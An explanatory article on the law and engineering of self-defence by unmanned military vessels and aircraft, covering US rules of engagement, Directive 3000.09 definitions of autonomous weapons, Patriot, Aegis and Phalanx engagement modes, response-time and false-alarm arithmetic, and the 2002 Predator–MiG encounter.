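# Self-defence by unmanned military systems and the move towards autonomous engagement decisions

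## Self-defence, engagement and autonomy: the basic terms

Self-defence by an unmanned system is the use of force to protect a military aircraft, vessel or ground vehicle that has no crew aboard. The vehicle may be remotely operated or run largely on its own software. Adversaries shoot at such vehicles, jam them and sometimes seize them, so armed forces want them to be able to protect themselves. The subject covers the rules on when forces may shoot in self-defence and how much of that decision they may leave to a machine.

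For decades, warships have carried weapons, such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system, that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without a fresh human command. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) count missile interceptors among the weapons that have always been autonomous under the most widely shared definition. But these weapons mostly protect ships and bases with people in them. The new case is the defence of a machine with nobody on board, often operating far from anyone who could look at an approaching boat and assess it.

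Suppose an unmanned patrol vessel is on watch in international waters during a tense peace. It carries radar, cameras, a loudspeaker and a machine gun. Its operators communicate with it by satellite from a control room several hundred kilometres away. The radar picks up a small boat three nautical miles off, heading straight for the vessel at 40 knots and due to reach it in four and a half minutes. The boat may carry smugglers who haven't noticed the vessel, sailors from an unfriendly navy who want to tow it home, or explosives and no people. Should the gun fire, and who or what decides?

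### Three meanings of self-defence

If the gun fires, the government that owns it will probably call the act self-defence. The term has three meanings here, which differ in who holds the right and what limits apply.

A state's right of self-defence is set out in the United Nations Charter, which forbids states to use force against each other but preserves, in Article 51, an "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" for any member state that comes under armed attack. "Individual" here means a state acting alone. A state that uses this right must report its actions to the Security Council. The threshold for an armed attack may also be high. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that only attacks of a certain scale and effect give rise to a right of self-defence, and it classed smaller clashes as frontier incidents. A speedboat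 ramming one patrol vessel could easily fall below that threshold.

Unit self-defence is a military commander's authority to protect a unit, such as a platoon, ship, aircraft or task force, against an attack or the threat of one. In US practice, it extends to other American forces nearby. The US rules make it an obligation as well as a right, so a commander who fails to defend the unit can be held accountable.

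Individual self-defence is a person's right to protect their own life or someone else's. Criminal law recognises it almost everywhere. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, excuses a person who acts reasonably and proportionately against an imminent and unlawful use of force.

Lawyers disagree about where the commander's authority comes from. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein treats a single unit's response to an armed attack as national self-defence on a small scale. Trumbull (2012), in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*, argues that it is a separate right under customary law, which is formed by what states do and accept as binding. He argues this partly on the practical ground that if every exchange of fire were national self-defence, each would have to be reported to the Security Council, and a soldier under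 fire in a mere frontier incident would have an uncertain right to shoot back. Two Australian air force lawyers, Henderson and Cavanagh, in *Unit Self-Defence*, doubt that it is a legal right at all. They see it as a term from rules of engagement that combines some delegated authority from the state, a reminder of the criminal law of self-defence, and an order to use force when certain triggers are present. Their account usefully shows which court would consider which question, and that part of what the term covers depends on a person being in danger.

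The disagreement affects whether orders can limit self-defence. Under the US rules, limits on a mission never reduce a commander's right to defend the unit, although the commander may restrict how individual members defend themselves. Australian doctrine is nearly the opposite. It treats self-defence as inherent in individuals and nations but not in units, whose authority to defend themselves exists unless rules of engagement or a superior commander modify it. Captain Stu Waters of the Royal Australian Navy illustrates this with a corporal in Afghanistan and the captain of a frigate off Yemen, both of whom have survived one attack and see the attacker coming back. The corporal may fire whatever his orders are, but the frigate's captain has to know what his orders allow.

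Waters wants this changed. He points out that the Australian navy's own manual of international law describes unit self-defence as a right that nobody can suspend. He also recalls, from his time as an instructor, how hard it was to devise a threat that would make trainee warfare officers defend their ship without first asking for wider orders. This is one instructor's memory, but it suggests that how a force describes the right can affect what its officers do. An Australian commander could receive an order to let the boat hit the patrol vessel. The US text does not allow such an order, provided the vessel counts as part of a unit.

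### Hostile act and hostile intent

The American terms come from the standing rules of engagement, an instruction that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, still treated the 2005 version as current. Much of the instruction is secret, but the core definitions are public, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy of the rest in response to a freedom of information request.

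A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated for protection, or force that directly prevents or impedes the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of either kind. If the people in the boat open fire on the patrol vessel, they commit a hostile act (assuming, again, that the definition covers the vessel). While they are merely approaching, hostile intent is the only possible ground for shooting, and somebody has to infer it from their behaviour.

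Under the US rules on self-defence, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and whether a threat is imminent is judged on everything the forces know at the time. Older law sounds stricter. After British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster demanded proof of a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some states still tie self-defence closely to that formula. Two allied navies watching the same boat on the same radar could therefore disagree about when they may shoot.

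The Australian naval manual lists signs that can help a captain judge hostile intent, including a fire-control radar locking on, a move into position to launch a weapon, and the other craft's distance, speed and bearing. The US rules also give examples, but these are redacted in the public version. The rules state that "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent", and that commanders are to use their best judgement, drawing on intelligence and on the political and military situation.

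An autonomous engagement decision is one in which a machine decides, under rules people set beforehand, to fire on a detected object. Speed and bearing are easy to measure and write into such rules, but context is much harder to include, such as a diplomatic quarrel the day before or local fishermen's habit of racing up to navy vessels. Waters adds that a force expecting trouble may show the same signs as a force about to cause it, and a captain who knows this can hesitate before firing.

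Even after hostile intent is found, the US rules call for a warning and a chance to withdraw where time and circumstances permit, which is what the loudspeaker is for. Force is permissible only while the hostile act or intent continues, so the authority to shoot at the boat lapses if it turns away and shows no further threat. The force used may be more intense than the threat, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what is needed to respond decisively.

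All of this applies to peacetime or conditions close to it. Once the proper US authority has declared a force hostile, American units may attack its members because they belong to that force, without waiting for a threatening act. In an open war with the navy that sent the boat, they would mainly need to identify the boat rather than guess its intentions. Most of the hard cases for defensive autonomy arise before that point.

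### Law, policy, doctrine and orders

People arguing about autonomous weapons often cite four kinds of text as though they were interchangeable.

Law, which includes the UN Charter, other treaties, customary law and the law of armed conflict, binds the state, and no defence ministry can waive it. Policy is what a government or ministry requires of itself. The main American example is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It sets out which weapons need an extra review by senior officials before the department develops or fields them, and the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The directive neither bans nor permits any particular type of weapon, although according to an analysis in Lawfare, people inside and outside the Pentagon widely believe that it bans some.

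Doctrine is a force's general guidance on how to fight, which the US usually issues as joint publications. Rules of engagement are orders on when, against whom and how forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law for political or strategic reasons. According to the US Army's chapter, for example, a limit on force can keep American actions from provoking an opponent into a "self-defense" response.

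For the patrol vessel, law determines whether the state may use force against the boat at all. Policy determines whether the navy was allowed to fit the gun with an automatic mode and what approval it needed. The staff planned the patrol using methods from doctrine, and the operator on watch follows rules of engagement. Permission at one level doesn't imply permission at the next, so the rules of engagement can forbid firing a weapon that has passed every policy review.

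Officials also blur these levels. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defence official says that Directive 3000.09 has always required a human operator "in the loop". In fact, the directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it expressly provides for weapons that fire without further input from an operator. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's joint targeting publication, revised in April 2026, now describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The publication and the reply could both be true, because the passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting and does not authorise any weapon.

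The policy may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The definitions below come from the 2023 text and may not match the updated version.

### Who selects the target

The directive defines autonomy in weapons in terms of two functions, selecting a target and engaging it. Selecting means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, and engaging means using force against it.

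A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. This is the detect-and-target arrangement, in which the machine finds and tracks targets and a person decides whether to fire. On the patrol vessel, the machine can find and track the boat, label it a probable threat, put it at the top of the operator's screen, aim the gun and time the shot, but the gun does not fire until the operator selects the boat. If the satellite link drops before then, the gun does not fire and the vessel may be lost.

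The operator's choice has to be fairly specific. A particular flotilla counts as a group that an operator can select, but a type of vessel does not. If an operator told the patrol vessel to fire on any fast attack craft that came within a mile, the operator would be setting a rule and the machine would be selecting the targets.

Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. On the patrol vessel, the software would compare the boat's behaviour with criteria that people had set before the patrol. If the boat met them, the gun would fire, whether or not anyone was watching.

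An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system works in the same way, except that an operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. In the control room, the screen might show that the gun will open fire when the boat is 500 metres away, and the gun will do so unless the operator stops it. The directive classes this system as fully autonomous, even though an operator supervises it, because the machine selects the target. If the operator is slow, distracted or cut off, the gun still fires, whereas a semi-autonomous gun would hold fire.

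These definitions are American, and others define the terms differently. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a serious gap now that the Pentagon is pushing to put AI in its weapons. Lundgren and Wood show how much the wording can matter. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, a test so demanding that the ministry could say it owned no autonomous weapons. The patrol vessel's gun would have failed that test in every mode, including the one in which it fires with nobody watching. The American definition is broad enough to cover landmines, so the directive has to exclude mines by name.

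### Rules for crews, and a vessel without one

Self-defence rules developed around people in danger. The public definitions in the 2005 standing rules refer to units, commanders and military members, but don't mention unmanned vehicles. In *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, Lin (2016) illustrated the difficulty with an anti-aircraft battery whose fire-control radar illuminates a crewed American aircraft. The pilot may have the right to destroy the radar with a missile. Lin asked whether the operator of an armed drone, who is safe somewhere else, would have the same right. He offered no answer, but expected that commanders would have to reinterpret or rewrite the rules.

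The patrol vessel raises the same question. It has nobody aboard to protect, and the boat poses no danger to its operators. Any authority to fire would have to come from the commander's right to defend a unit, if an uncrewed vessel can be one or belong to one, or from the state's right to protect its equipment. The 2023 directive lists the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles as a separate purpose from the defence of vehicles with people aboard, but the list determines which weapons need senior review and does not authorise anyone to fire.

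## How a defensive weapon gets from detection to firing

Using the patrol vessel's gun against the boat takes nine steps. A sensor detects the boat and a computer tracks it. A person or machine then classifies the boat (works out what kind of object it is), identifies whose it is and judges how dangerous it is. The last four steps are to decide whether to shoot, choose a weapon, fire it and check the result. Armed forces call this sequence a kill chain, and a machine can carry out any part of it, including the decision to shoot.

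Navies gave parts of the sequence to computers because people couldn't do the calculations fast enough. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) describes how crews coordinated separate sensors and weapons by hand just after the Second World War. Once radar began to direct anti-aircraft weapons, only a computer could keep the radar and the missile working together. Aegis, which entered service in 1983, joined a radar, command displays and missile launchers into one highly automated system for defending ships against air attack. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from threats that get past its other defences. Patriot is the US Army's land-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. There are many similar systems, and *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists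 the automated features of 28 air-defence systems.

### From an echo to an identity

Detection turns raw sensor data, such as radar echoes, heat or radio signals, into a contact, which is a report that something is present in a certain direction and usually at a certain distance. Sensors miss real objects among sea waves and report objects that don't exist. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a case from the 2003 Iraq war in which radar interference caused a Patriot system to show a ballistic missile that wasn't there.

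Tracking joins successive contacts into a path, from which a computer calculates the object's course, speed and altitude and predicts where it will go next. The Aegis radar can follow more than 100 objects while it searches for new ones and guides missiles, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). When two boats pass close together, a computer can swap their tracks and attach what the crew knew about one boat to the other. Comparing data from several sensors reduces such errors. The U.S. Navy's *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a training text, describes a ship self-defence system that combines several radars with a receiver for radio emissions and friend-or-foe equipment.

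Classification uses the track and any other measurable features to assign the object a type, such as missile, aircraft, boat or bird. Errors can occur when objects of different types share those features. In 2003 a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile, and the unit shot it down.

Identification then establishes whose object it is. For aircraft, the defender usually sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft automatically returns the right code. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* lists three labels for the result, unknown, friendly and hostile, while an older U.S. Army manual has six, including "true friend", "assumed friend" and "special friend". A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment may be broken or the aircraft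 may be civilian. Small boats usually carry no equipment that could reply. The boat approaching the patrol vessel would therefore probably stay "unknown", and the response would depend heavily on what the rules allow against unknown objects.

### From a threat to a shot

A person or a computer judges the threat by combining the object's identity with its movement and ranking it against everything else in the area. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on autonomous weapons, gives direction and speed as examples of what Israel's Iron Dome uses to judge whether an object is a viable target. Direction and speed are almost enough to judge a rocket, because they determine where it will land. They are only a clue to whether a boat is a threat, since a smuggler and an attacker can follow the same course.

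The decision to order the weapon to engage or hold fire depends on that ranking, the weapon's operating mode and any limits people have set. The Department of Defense directive requires a weapon to complete engagements within the time and area its commander intends, and to break off or ask an operator if it can't. A decision can be wrong even when every earlier step was right, because criteria that suited one situation may not suit another.

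Next the system matches the threats to weapons that are loaded, in range and free to fire. A poor match can send two missiles at one target while another gets through, or point a gun across a friendly ship. The self-defence system in the Navy's training text can also respond by jamming the threat's electronics or launching decoys. The decision to respond can therefore be separated from the decision to use lethal force, and the patrol vessel could have an automatic mode for one without the other.

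Firing is mostly mechanical. In Patriot, the computer sends a launch command, the radar makes contact with the missile after launch, and a seeker on the missile finds the target near the end of the flight. If the seeker finds something else, the missile may hit that instead.

The last step is to assess the result and decide whether to stop, fire again or move to the next target. Phalanx does this by itself, according to the U.S. Navy. A system that misjudges the result wastes ammunition on falling debris or stops too early. When the target is a boat, a person or the system must also check whether it has turned away, because the authority to shoot lapses if it has. A check designed for missiles only needs to establish whether the target is destroyed, because missiles don't break off an attack.

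### Where a decision becomes a veto

An operator's decision differs from a veto in what happens if the operator does nothing. Hawley explains the difference between Patriot's two operating modes in these terms. In semi-automatic mode, the system finds and ranks targets but doesn't fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The veto continues after launch because an operator can still abort a Patriot missile in flight, which isn't possible with a gun's bullets.

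A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected on an incoming course at that height would have been an enemy warhead. Patriot works much lower, in air shared with friendly and civilian aircraft, and early guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles that came too fast for an operator to take part in each step. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, and that operators have few chances to influence its decisions once it is running.

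Crews have improvised points at which a person can stop an engagement. During the 2003 Iraq War, some Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could review a target before firing. This also made the routine order to ready the launchers an order to fire, and one officer gave it without intending to fire.

Aegis has finer controls. The U.S. Navy's *Fire Control Systems*, another training text, explains that operators manage it with "doctrine statements", which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A statement might, for example, apply to any unidentified object that is heading for the ship below a certain altitude and above a certain speed and returns no friendly code. The real values are not public. A U.S. Navy specification for combat-system documents also describes people inserting doctrine by hand to adjust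 the system's automated reactions. An operator can therefore make an important decision hours before any target appears. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems, presents Aegis's automation as a way to minimise the system's dependence on operators. That is accurate for the moment of firing but omits the work of writing the statements.

The Navy describes Phalanx as the only deployed close-in weapon that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess on its own. The current version, Block 1B, added a camera-like sensor and the ability to fire at small fast boats, helicopters and drones. RTX, the manufacturer, says on its page *Last line of defense* that this version also has control stations where operators can track and identify a target by eye before an engagement. Neither RTX nor the Navy says that operators have to identify the target by eye before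 the gun fires.

According to *Warfare*, a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in an area is not human-controlled just because it has an off switch, since the gun chooses and fires at its own targets once it is on. The entry adds that people monitor and react far more slowly than such weapons do. It also uses "selection" differently from the Pentagon. In the entry, a system selects an object by locating it with radar, and judging whether to attack is part of engagement. A gun that only finds and tracks boats would already be selecting them in this sense, so people using the two definitions could agree on every fact about the patrol vessel and still disagree about which of its functions were automated.

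### How much time there is

The usual reason for choosing automatic fire is speed, and for missiles the arithmetic is persuasive. A missile that skims the sea stays hidden from a ship's radar until it comes over the horizon. If the radar is h₁ metres above the water and the missile h₂ metres, the radar can first detect it at a distance of about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres.

The formula comes from geometry. From a height h, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away, where R is the radius of the Earth. Radar waves bend slightly downwards in the atmosphere, so engineers use a value for R that is a third larger than the true one, which gives the factor of 4.12.

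A radar on a 15-metre mast could detect a missile flying 5 metres above the sea from about 25 kilometres away. A small unmanned vessel might have a 3-metre mast, which would reduce that distance to about 16 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile would cover the longer distance in 84 seconds and the shorter one in 55. At 900 metres a second, it would take 28 and 18 seconds.

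Only part of that time is available for deciding whether to fire. Suppose the radar and computer take 4 seconds to establish a track and classify it, and the defence needs 5 seconds to fire and destroy the missile at a safe distance. If an operator ashore must approve, communication takes another 2 seconds, and the operator needs 10 to notice the alert, understand it, decide and respond. These times are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any real system.

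| Radar height | Missile speed | Time from horizon to impact | Left after machine steps (9 s) | Left after link and operator too (21 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 300 m/s | 84 s | 75 s | 63 s |
| 3 m | 300 m/s | 55 s | 46 s | 34 s |
| 15 m | 900 m/s | 28 s | 19 s | 7 s |
| 3 m | 900 m/s | 18 s | 9 s | −3 s |

In the worst case, the small vessel is hit before its operator's command can take effect. Delay on the satellite link is only a minor cause. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a satellite in high orbit and back, and even if the whole 2-second delay vanished, the defence would still be a second late. Most of the time lost is the operator's thinking time, which a sailor on board would need as well. The greater problem with the link is that it can fail altogether. Putting the gun in a supervised automatic mode would save the vessel in this case, but the supervisor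 would have no real chance to intervene, because a veto takes as long as an approval.

The horizon figure is also a best case for one radar, since a small missile among waves may go unnoticed for longer, although an aircraft or another ship could give earlier warning. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, published by JAPCC, NATO's air-power centre in Germany, predicts that the time available to respond will approach zero against hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Extra approvals add to the time needed before firing. After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force required its own authorisation for each launch, even in self-defence. Hawley observes that the time to engage a ballistic missile is often too short for this, and that the order in effect removed Patriot from combat.

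None of this applies to the boat, which travels about 21 metres a second at 40 knots and needs roughly four minutes to get from three nautical miles out to within 500 metres of the patrol vessel. The radar, the link, the operator and the gun take up only 21 seconds of that. A dozen boats at once, or a broken link, could still leave the operator unable to respond to each one. But against a single boat with the link working, speed is a poor argument for automating the decision to fire. The difficulty is that the operator may still not know what the boat is doing after watching it for four minutes.

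### Hostile intent as a set of measurements

Software can't measure hostile intent, so someone has to define it using conditions that software can check. For the patrol vessel, a programmer might write that a boat shows hostile intent if it is unidentified, is moving faster than 30 knots, has come within 1,000 metres, is on course to pass within 200 metres and hasn't turned after a warning (the numbers are invented). Each condition is sensible, and a machine can check all five many times a second.

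The rule leaves out the reason for the behaviour, so it works the same way for a bomber and for a teenager showing off to friends. It also classes a boat at 31 knots as an attacker but not one at 29, although no sailor would see a difference. Hawley calls algorithms "brittle" when they can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He adds that the unclear cases are left to human operators, if they have the time and expertise.

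People also make this kind of mistake. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) examined how American, British, French and German forces applied self-defence and hostile intent in Afghanistan, using more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers. Many of the soldiers faced real bombs and ambushes and had to rely on visible cues. International forces shot farmers digging irrigation ditches, because people who plant roadside bombs also dig. They shot civilians who ran away during night raids, because running could be a tactical manoeuvre. A British journalist saw American soldiers shoot a man crossing a river with a yellow plastic container, a type used for water, petrol and home-made bombs. The man was unarmed and carried nothing for making a bomb.

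In another case, soldiers at a checkpoint fired on a speeding car that was taking a pregnant woman to hospital. An American commander told Gaston that the soldiers had followed the rules of engagement and that the Afghans had done nothing wrong. A better speed sensor would not have changed the result, because the soldiers had judged the speed correctly but misjudged the intention. A machine applying the same rule would also have fired.

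Other evidence suggests these were not freak events. Gaston cites a US Army lessons-learned centre's finding that the vast majority of civilian casualties in Afghanistan happened in self-defence situations, and a Pentagon study that listed mistaken perceptions of hostile intent among the leading causes. But neither finding gives an error rate. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many people with unclear intentions the soldiers correctly left alone, and interviews about memorable incidents can't supply that number. Gaston's study therefore shows that the human standard against which people compare machines is poor and largely unmeasured, but it doesn't prove that a machine would do better.

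Gaston also found that soldiers disagreed about what a cue meant. A French commander described a shepherd talking on his phone, apparently reporting a convoy's movements. The commander would not have ordered soldiers to shoot, but believed that many other international forces would have fired. An American officer who had led training argued that a woman who shone a light on soldiers breaking into her home at night was showing hostile intent, because the light could reveal them to the enemy. A programmer who writes "hostile intent" into a weapon has to choose between such views, and a weapon shared by several allies would apply one country's choice for all of them.

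Gaston describes how soldiers in Afghanistan learned to curb some of their broadest judgements about threats. Such improvement depends on finding out afterwards who the dead person was, as the soldiers did with the man carrying the container. If a patrol vessel sinks a boat at night and has nobody aboard to search the water, its owners may not know whether the rule worked. If the rule is wrong, every vessel with the same software will repeat the mistake until somebody notices. However, an unmanned vessel can risk waiting longer than a frightened soldier can, because it feels no fear and has no crew to protect.

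### How often an alarm is right

Accurate software can still be wrong most of the time if attacks are rare. Suppose that a fleet of patrol vessels meets 10,000 boats and only one is attacking. The software raises an alarm for 99% of attackers and for 1% of innocent boats. It will almost certainly catch the attacker. It will also raise an alarm for about 100 of the 9,999 innocent boats, so the chance that any particular alarm is real is

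0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 99.99), or about 1%.

If a war has begun and half of the 10,000 boats are attacking, the same software gives 4,950 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so an alarm is right 99% of the time. Alarms are more reliable than before only because the proportion of attackers, which statisticians call the base rate, has risen.

In general, suppose a fraction p of encounters are attacks, and the software raises an alarm in a fraction d of attacks and a fraction f of innocent encounters. The probability that an alarm is correct is then dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p)). For an alarm to be right half the time in the peaceful example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Testers would struggle to prove a rate that low, because to be 95% confident of it they would need about 30,000 realistic encounters with innocent boats and no false alarms.

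A warning helps because it acts as a second test. If nine in ten innocent boats turn away when they hear the loudspeaker and attackers never do, about 10 of the 100 falsely suspected boats remain. An alarm that continues after the warning is then right about 9% of the time. This is a large improvement, but a gun firing on every such alarm would still hit about ten innocent boats for each attacker. In practice, false alarms also tend to cluster. Local fishermen who race up to the vessel every morning, for example, will set off the same alarm each time.

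For the same reason, success against missiles is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform against boats. Hardly anything innocent flies five metres above the sea towards a warship at 900 metres a second, so a very high proportion of objects that meet those criteria are attackers. Many innocent boats, however, go fast and come close. A commander who switches a weapon to automatic is, in effect, estimating the proportion of attackers among the objects that will meet its criteria, and that estimate can go out of date. If the commander makes it during a battle and the fighting then stops, the same setting becomes far more dangerous to everyone nearby.

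### What the machine decides

A system of the Phalanx or Aegis type makes an autonomous engagement decision by applying criteria that people chose earlier. Engineers decided which features to measure, officers or operators set the thresholds, and a commander judged that the circumstances called for an automatic mode. They all exercised judgement about a class of objects that might appear, but none of them judged the particular boat.

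Whether that is enough human judgement depends heavily on how narrow the class is. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers a system that a commander allows to fire automatically for ten minutes, in an empty stretch of sea, at objects flying faster than any civilian aircraft, where almost nothing could be mistaken for a target. It also covers one allowed to fire for a month at fast boats near a fishing port, where the commander has approved a long series of shootings without knowing who the targets will be.

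In older systems, an engineer could write down the rule for telling a missile from an aircraft. A learned classifier is software that instead works out its own rule from examples, typically thousands of labelled images, and gives each possible label a score. *Warfare* notes that these systems use computer vision very similar to that in self-driving cars, although the training data may differ, so civilian companies are helping to advance military systems. On the patrol vessel, a camera with a good classifier could recognise fishing nets, a mounted gun or an empty cockpit, providing some of the context that a simple rule based on a boat's speed and bearing leaves out.

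People still choose the criteria, but less directly, by selecting and labelling the training examples and deciding how high a score must be before the weapon may fire. They may not be able to say which features of an image produced the score, or how the classifier will behave in weather or with a type of boat absent from its training data. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to deception are design problems, not operator problems, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. The group therefore wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The argument fits Patriot's history, since its crews inherited an automatic mode they could hardly adjust. The 2023 directive already requires technology that relevant personnel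 can audit and explain, and AI that can withstand spoofing, but this does not show that any particular classifier meets those requirements.

Most such software learns before deployment and then stays fixed until its owners update it, so testers at least examine the version that will go to sea. Lundgren and Wood conclude that systems that keep learning in use almost certainly could not undergo the testing a weapon needs before it enters service, because the program might change after the tests. They add that autonomy doesn't require learning, or even AI, since a purely mechanical weapon can meet the standard definition.

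Better images also don't solve the problem of intent. Engineers can train a classifier to recognise missiles using pictures of missiles, but to train one to recognise hostile intent, they would need examples that someone had labelled hostile. Often the only available label is what a soldier or sailor believed at the time. If the training data came from patrols like those in Gaston's study, the man with the yellow container might well appear in it as a correctly identified threat.

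## How unmanned aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles defend themselves

Besides firing its gun, the patrol vessel could protect itself by speeding away, launching decoys, jamming the boat's radio, locking its own controls, sounding a warning or dazzling the boat's driver with a bright light. Several of these need no judgement about what the people in the boat intend, because reacting to the wrong boat would do little harm.

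### Measures with and without force

Evasion means turning away or staying out of range. It uses no force, and software already steers unmanned vehicles around obstacles, so an automatic retreat needs little new authority. But if a patrol vessel retreats from every fast boat, an adversary can drive it out of an area with a few speedboats.

Decoys give an incoming missile something else to follow, such as a flare that burns hotter than an aircraft's engine or a cloud of metal strips that reflects radar. They rarely hurt anyone, and crewed aircraft and ships have long carried systems that release them automatically.

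Jamming, which drowns a radio or radar signal in noise, is harder to classify. Jamming the seeker of a missile already in flight affects little besides the missile. Jamming satellite navigation around the patrol vessel could also mislead fishing boats and tankers. A navy whose radar fails during a crisis may take the failure for the start of an attack.

Anti-tamper measures protect a vehicle's secrets after capture. Iran and China have both seized uncrewed American naval craft. The owner can encrypt the data, set the computers to erase it if anybody opens the casing, and disable the controls so that a captor can't drive the vehicle away. None of these measures uses force, but deliberately sinking a vessel might count as force if boarders are on deck.

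Warnings by loudspeaker, light or radio use no force, but a warning shot involves firing a weapon near people. Using non-lethal weapons, such as water cannon and dazzling lasers, is a use of force. Their makers intend them to hinder people without killing them, but they can still cause deaths. For example, a boat driver who is dazzled at 40 knots may crash.

Other defences use weapons that destroy their targets, and it matters a great deal whether those targets have people aboard. An interceptor aimed at a missile or an uncrewed explosive boat destroys only equipment, which US policy calls a materiel target. A missile aimed at the aircraft that launched the attack will probably kill the crew. Governments call both self-defence, but a false alarm in the first case usually wastes an interceptor, while in the second it can kill the passengers of an airliner.

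### Aircraft

In 2002 the US Air Force was flying Predators, slow propeller-driven surveillance drones, as part of American and British patrols of the no-fly zones over Iraq. Iraqi ground fire had brought down at least two Predators the year before. The Air Force armed some of the drones with Stingers, small heat-seeking missiles, so that they could defend themselves against Iraqi fighters. *How the Predator Grew Teeth* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) reports that the Air Force needed only 91 days to certify the missile on the aircraft.

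On 23 December 2002 an Iraqi MiG-25 attacked one of the armed Predators. CBS News' *Iraqi Jet, U.S. Spy-Plane Dogfight* describes the drone's video, in which the MiG launches a missile and the Predator fires a Stinger in reply. The Stinger falls short and the Iraqi missile hits. People almost certainly made the decision to fire, because crews flew Predators from a trailer and none of the accounts mentions an automatic firing mode. The video also suggests that firing was easy to justify under the rules of engagement, because the MiG had already committed a hostile act.

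The crew lost because the Predator flew at less than 100 miles an hour and its missiles had a shorter range than the MiG's. TWZ, an American defence news site, gives a slightly different account of the miss, in which the hot exhaust of the Iraqi missile confused the Stinger's seeker. It also says the MiG fired from beyond the distance at which a Stinger could lock on. If that is right, a computer that reacted instantly would have done no better than the crew.

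The encounter's effect is less clear. Air & Space Forces Magazine states that Iraq made no further attacks on the drones, and infers that its air force saw no point in fighting armed Predators. But CBS News reported two weeks after the shootdown that Iraqi jets had again entered the southern no-fly zone, and that Pentagon officials believed the pilots were hoping to find another Predator, which suggests they had not been deterred. The invasion of Iraq followed within three months, leaving very little time to judge the effect. TWZ's writer had also heard that the Americans had been using Predators as bait, and that this one flew towards the MiG and did not try to escape. That is hearsay, but if true, "self-defence" does not describe the mission well.

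The first official account did not mention the Stinger. Rhem (2002), in *Iraqi Plane Shoots Down American Predator Unmanned Aircraft*, reported for the Pentagon's news service that the drone was "assumed lost", and quoted Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld as saying that nobody knew for sure that Iraq had shot it down. Iraq claimed the kill the same day, according to PBS (2002). There was no pilot to interview, so outsiders depended on whichever government chose to release its recording.

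The MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, has fired air-to-air missiles in tests. In November 2017 one hit a small target drone with a heat-seeking missile, a test an Air Force colonel later disclosed in an interview (Molenda, 2018, *MQ-9 Reaper Scored Air-to-Air Kill in 2017*). In a second test, in September 2020, a Reaper fired an AIM-9X Sidewinder at a target drone that imitated a cruise missile. *MQ-9 Reaper Drone Fires Live AIM-9X Block II AAM At BQM-167 Target* (The Aviationist, 2020) reports that the remote crew received information about the target from other sensors on the network, found and tracked it themselves, and manoeuvred the Reaper into firing position. Under the US directive's definitions this was semi-autonomous at most, because people selected the target.

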